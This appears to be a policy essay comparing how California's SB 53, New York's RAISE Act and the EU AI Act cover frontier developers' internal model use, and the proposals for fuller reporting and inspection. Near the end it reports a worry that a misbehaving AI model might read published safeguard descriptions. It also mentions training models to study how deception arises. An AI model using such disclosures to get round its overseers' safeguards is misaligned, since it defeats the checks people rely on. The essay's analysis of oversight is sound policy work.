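California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on large developers. According to Kwon and Casper, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. It must review its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of its internal-use risk assessments.

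New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly the same text as California's law. It adds a register, which requires a large developer to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and to renew the statement every two years. The version that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026 has no equivalent of California's protection for whistleblowers.

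The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which include large language models, began to apply in August 2025. A code of practice explains how to comply, though it binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories give the European AI Office a report on each model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, this report must describe how the company uses the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

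| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on internal use | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Description of the model's uses, in a Model Report |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | When the model goes on the market, then after material changes |
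| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The EU requirement comes closest to addressing research speed because it covers the use of one model to develop another, which links one round of AI-assisted research to the next. But a company must submit the detailed report only when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework, along with reports of any serious incidents.

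The American laws leave a similar gap in what the public sees. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Californian officials may share the confidential summaries with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but not with the public.

### Whether the AI Act covers models used only in-house

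The EU rules may not apply to a model that only its developer uses. Pistillo calls this an open question but finds more support for the view that they do apply.

The EU AI Act's article on scope covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Read literally, the Act covers a company's internal coding assistant once staff start using it, but not the language model inside it.

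Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, narrows this gap. Under it, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, files and permissions to do much research, so nearly every model that matters to the research loop would be part of such a system. Pistillo considers this the more persuasive argument for covering internal models. He adds that otherwise the Act would oddly apply to a company's weaker in-house systems but exempt its most capable ones.

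The same recital says the obligations for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on future models is such a process. The obvious reply is that this research is how the company makes its next product. That reply is stronger when the model writes training code than when it explores ideas that may never be used in a product.

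Two articles provide further exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, since the preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. He draws the boundary by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which counts work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train only to study how deception arises, but not one that improves the company's training methods. He admits that the analogy has limits, because some scientific research, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous in scale.

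Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that comes before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when internal use begins. Even on that reading, a company could delay that point by describing its engineers' first weeks with a checkpoint as testing.

Where a system and its output are used may matter as much as any of these arguments. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service in the EU, organisations there that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. It would probably cover an American developer's internal system if the developer's staff in the EU used the system or its output. It is much less clear that the Act covers a system whose users and output all stay in California.

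### What regulators can miss

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses the laws share: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. The dispute over the AI Act is one example of unclear scope. Another is the word "extensively", which neither American statute defines. It could refer to how long a model is used, how much it is used, or how far the company relies on its output. A company can therefore decide for itself when a trial by a few dozen engineers has become extensive use.

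Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under criteria the company wrote itself. Quarterly summaries are also slow compared with the pace of research. If a company gives its researchers a better model every two months, a third of those models will be introduced and superseded between quarterly reporting dates.

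The third weakness, and the hardest to fix, is that the American summaries contain a company's conclusions without the test results behind them, and neither law provides for independent checks. A regulator also has to know that a system exists before asking about it. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, the Department of Energy could request code, training data and even model weights, but only from developers it had already identified. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves its developer's custody. New York's register will identify the developers but not the models they run.

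### Two proposals for fuller reports

In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a reporting template by Delaney and colleagues for all three sets of rules. Under the template, a company would report on any system that is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new kind of training that makes its aims harder to check. If such a system undermines the company's earlier argument that its internal use is safe, the company would send the regulator an updated argument within 14 days. It would also report quarterly to cover small changes that add up.

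The argument must address whether a model, or a malicious employee, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. Evidence about means includes how much the model contributes to AI research, so the template can also help readers judge speed. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed and coded, and how much goes to experiments that people did. They also suggest comparing spending on research done by AI with human researchers' salaries, and testing AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. For staff surveys, they suggest recording how long people spent on each question, which would help readers judge polls like Anthropic's.

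Charnock and colleagues presented their proposal at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They sort disclosures into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on relevant benchmarks, and what share of the company's internal AI computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
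- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards the company has and how it has tested them.
- **Governance:** which uses it forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer standalone reports to sections in system cards, because companies publish system cards only when they release a model, and the cards may leave out research unconnected to that release. They single out four questions for companies unwilling to answer everything. Two are relevant to research speed: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, and how much of the work on the training pipeline people still review.

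### Which items would reveal the cycle time

Neither proposal includes a specific question about when staff first used each model. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many models a company uses internally and for how long, but gave these questions lower priority. This is reasonable for judging safety, since a model's permissions matter more than its start date, but start dates matter most for estimating the effective cycle time.

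| Information | What it would show | Who would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first regular use of each model | The interval between successive internal models | Regulators, approximately, under the 14-day rule that Delaney and colleagues propose |
| Number of models in internal use | How many steps the public releases hide | Nobody under either proposal |
| Which models helped to build which | Whether one model's work improved a later one | The European AI Office, for models on the market |
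| Compute spent on experiments by AI and by people | How much of the research AI directs | Regulators, if companies follow Delaney and colleagues |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | How fast training methods are improving | Regulators, if companies follow Delaney and colleagues |

Dates give only a lower limit on the cycle time, because one model's work may not improve the next model. To find the actual cycle time, an outsider would also need to know which models contributed to which.

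The last item in the table can be used to calculate the speed of progress. Suppose the compute needed to reach a certain benchmark score falls by 60 per cent in one year and 80 per cent in the next. Training methods become 2.5 times as efficient in the first year and 5 times as efficient in the second. Because these gains multiply, their logarithms should be compared, which shows that progress was about 1.8 times as fast in the second year. This figure combines the work of people and AI. The split in experimental compute would help to separate the two, but only roughly, because an AI agent can use a great deal of compute on a routine search, while a researcher's best idea may need only one small test.

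### How old the public information is

Since the legal summaries are confidential, the public depends mostly on what companies publish by choice, such as OpenAI's training loss. The most regular source is Anthropic's series of Risk Reports. Its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to publishing these reports online, with redactions for matters such as its training methods, and to seeking outside reviews of them. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but changed his mind because the 186-page August 2026 edition contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

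That edition came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, so its latest information was already 30 days old. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic issues a new edition every three to six months. On that schedule, the latest information in the August report will be four to seven months old when the next edition replaces it.

Many models spend much less time than that in exclusive internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. The table gives the chance that a Risk Report would reveal a model before its release, assuming each report has a 30-day lag and its date is unrelated to the model's.

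| Time in exclusive internal use | Reports every three months | Reports every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 13% | 7% |
| 3 months | 67% | 34% |
| 6 months | 100% | 84% |

The reports therefore mainly reveal the models that a company keeps unreleased the longest, such as Model 2. A reader who relied on them alone would overestimate how long internal use usually lasts. Other documents partly correct this, such as the system card that gave the date when Mythos Preview was first used internally.

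Outdated information is a bigger problem when progress is fast. At their recent rate, the Mythos models gain about 9 points on Anthropic's capability index in four months and about 16 in seven. Both gains are larger than the jump that made Mythos Preview stand out.

Judgements also go out of date quickly. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, though it was less confident of this than before. Twelve weeks later, METR found that the pace had about doubled, but not entirely because of AI. System cards that Anthropic published in between had given some warning of this.

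### What inspectors add

An outside inspector can see models and records that a company would not publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access METR had to these models and to non-public information about how the four companies used them.

METR reported, in a line that Pistillo quotes, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is a lead of 2.5 points. METR's average is a better basis for a general estimate than the scattered dates in system cards, because it covers four companies over the same period and comes from someone who had seen the models. But it could hide large differences between companies. For example, one could have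 been five months ahead of the public and the other three only one month each.

A single inspection can measure the lead but can't show whether it is changing. Suppose METR repeated the study after a year and found an average lead of four months. Internal models would then have made in ten months the progress that took public models twelve, so the companies' research would have been 20 per cent faster than their releases suggested.

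Inspection findings can also be slow to reach the public. METR published the report on 19 May, seven weeks after the period it covered ended. By then, a typical model with a six-week lead would have been released. METR's *Featured Research* lists 8 May as the publication date for its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. But METR published its investigation of Anthropic's acceleration only a week after finishing it.

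These inspections all depend on the companies' consent. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, would come closer to that arrangement. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

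It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic was similar in some ways, but it began a month before Amodei's essay, so it isn't evidence that the embedded evaluators have started work. If they do start, they could record the day a checkpoint enters regular use instead of reconstructing it months later. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish such dates, but Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report.

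### The case against fuller disclosure

Trade secrets are the most common objection. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of model families and computing budgets could alert rivals to a new pretraining run long before release, and that a list of internal uses could give competitors ideas. Describing a company's safeguards would also help anyone trying to get round them. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI model might read the reports too. They would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex.

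Reporting also takes money and staff time, particularly if a company has to run demanding benchmarks on every internal model. Charnock and colleagues haven't estimated how much, but they expect companies to spend most of it at the start, when they first inventory their internal models. They expect later reports to take less because companies already prepare similar material for regulators and system cards.

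Another objection to disclosure is that it could speed up the race it is meant to monitor. If one company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal research, others might feel they had to follow. Companies may also look for problems less carefully if they have to publish what they find.

The usual reply is to give the public a summary and show the rest in confidence to regulators and trusted evaluators. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle commercial secrets this way. This answers much of the objection where safety is concerned, but it does little to help outsiders judge the speed of research for themselves.

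Disclosing dates of first use is easier to justify than disclosing most of the other items. A company already knows these dates, so reporting them takes almost no effort, and they reveal no methods. Publishing them three months late would remove most of their value to competitors, yet a series of dates would still show whether the intervals between them were shrinking. A date would reveal the existence of a model that the company never releases, but Anthropic has already disclosed that much about Model 2. Compute figures are more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing them in normalised form, for example as a share of the total instead of a number of chips.

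All of this assumes that companies report accurately. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could be used against them later. But the record deters false statements only if someone can compare it with what happened, which requires an inspector or an employee who speaks up. California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed that the company had reported the wrong date for a model's first use might not be covered.
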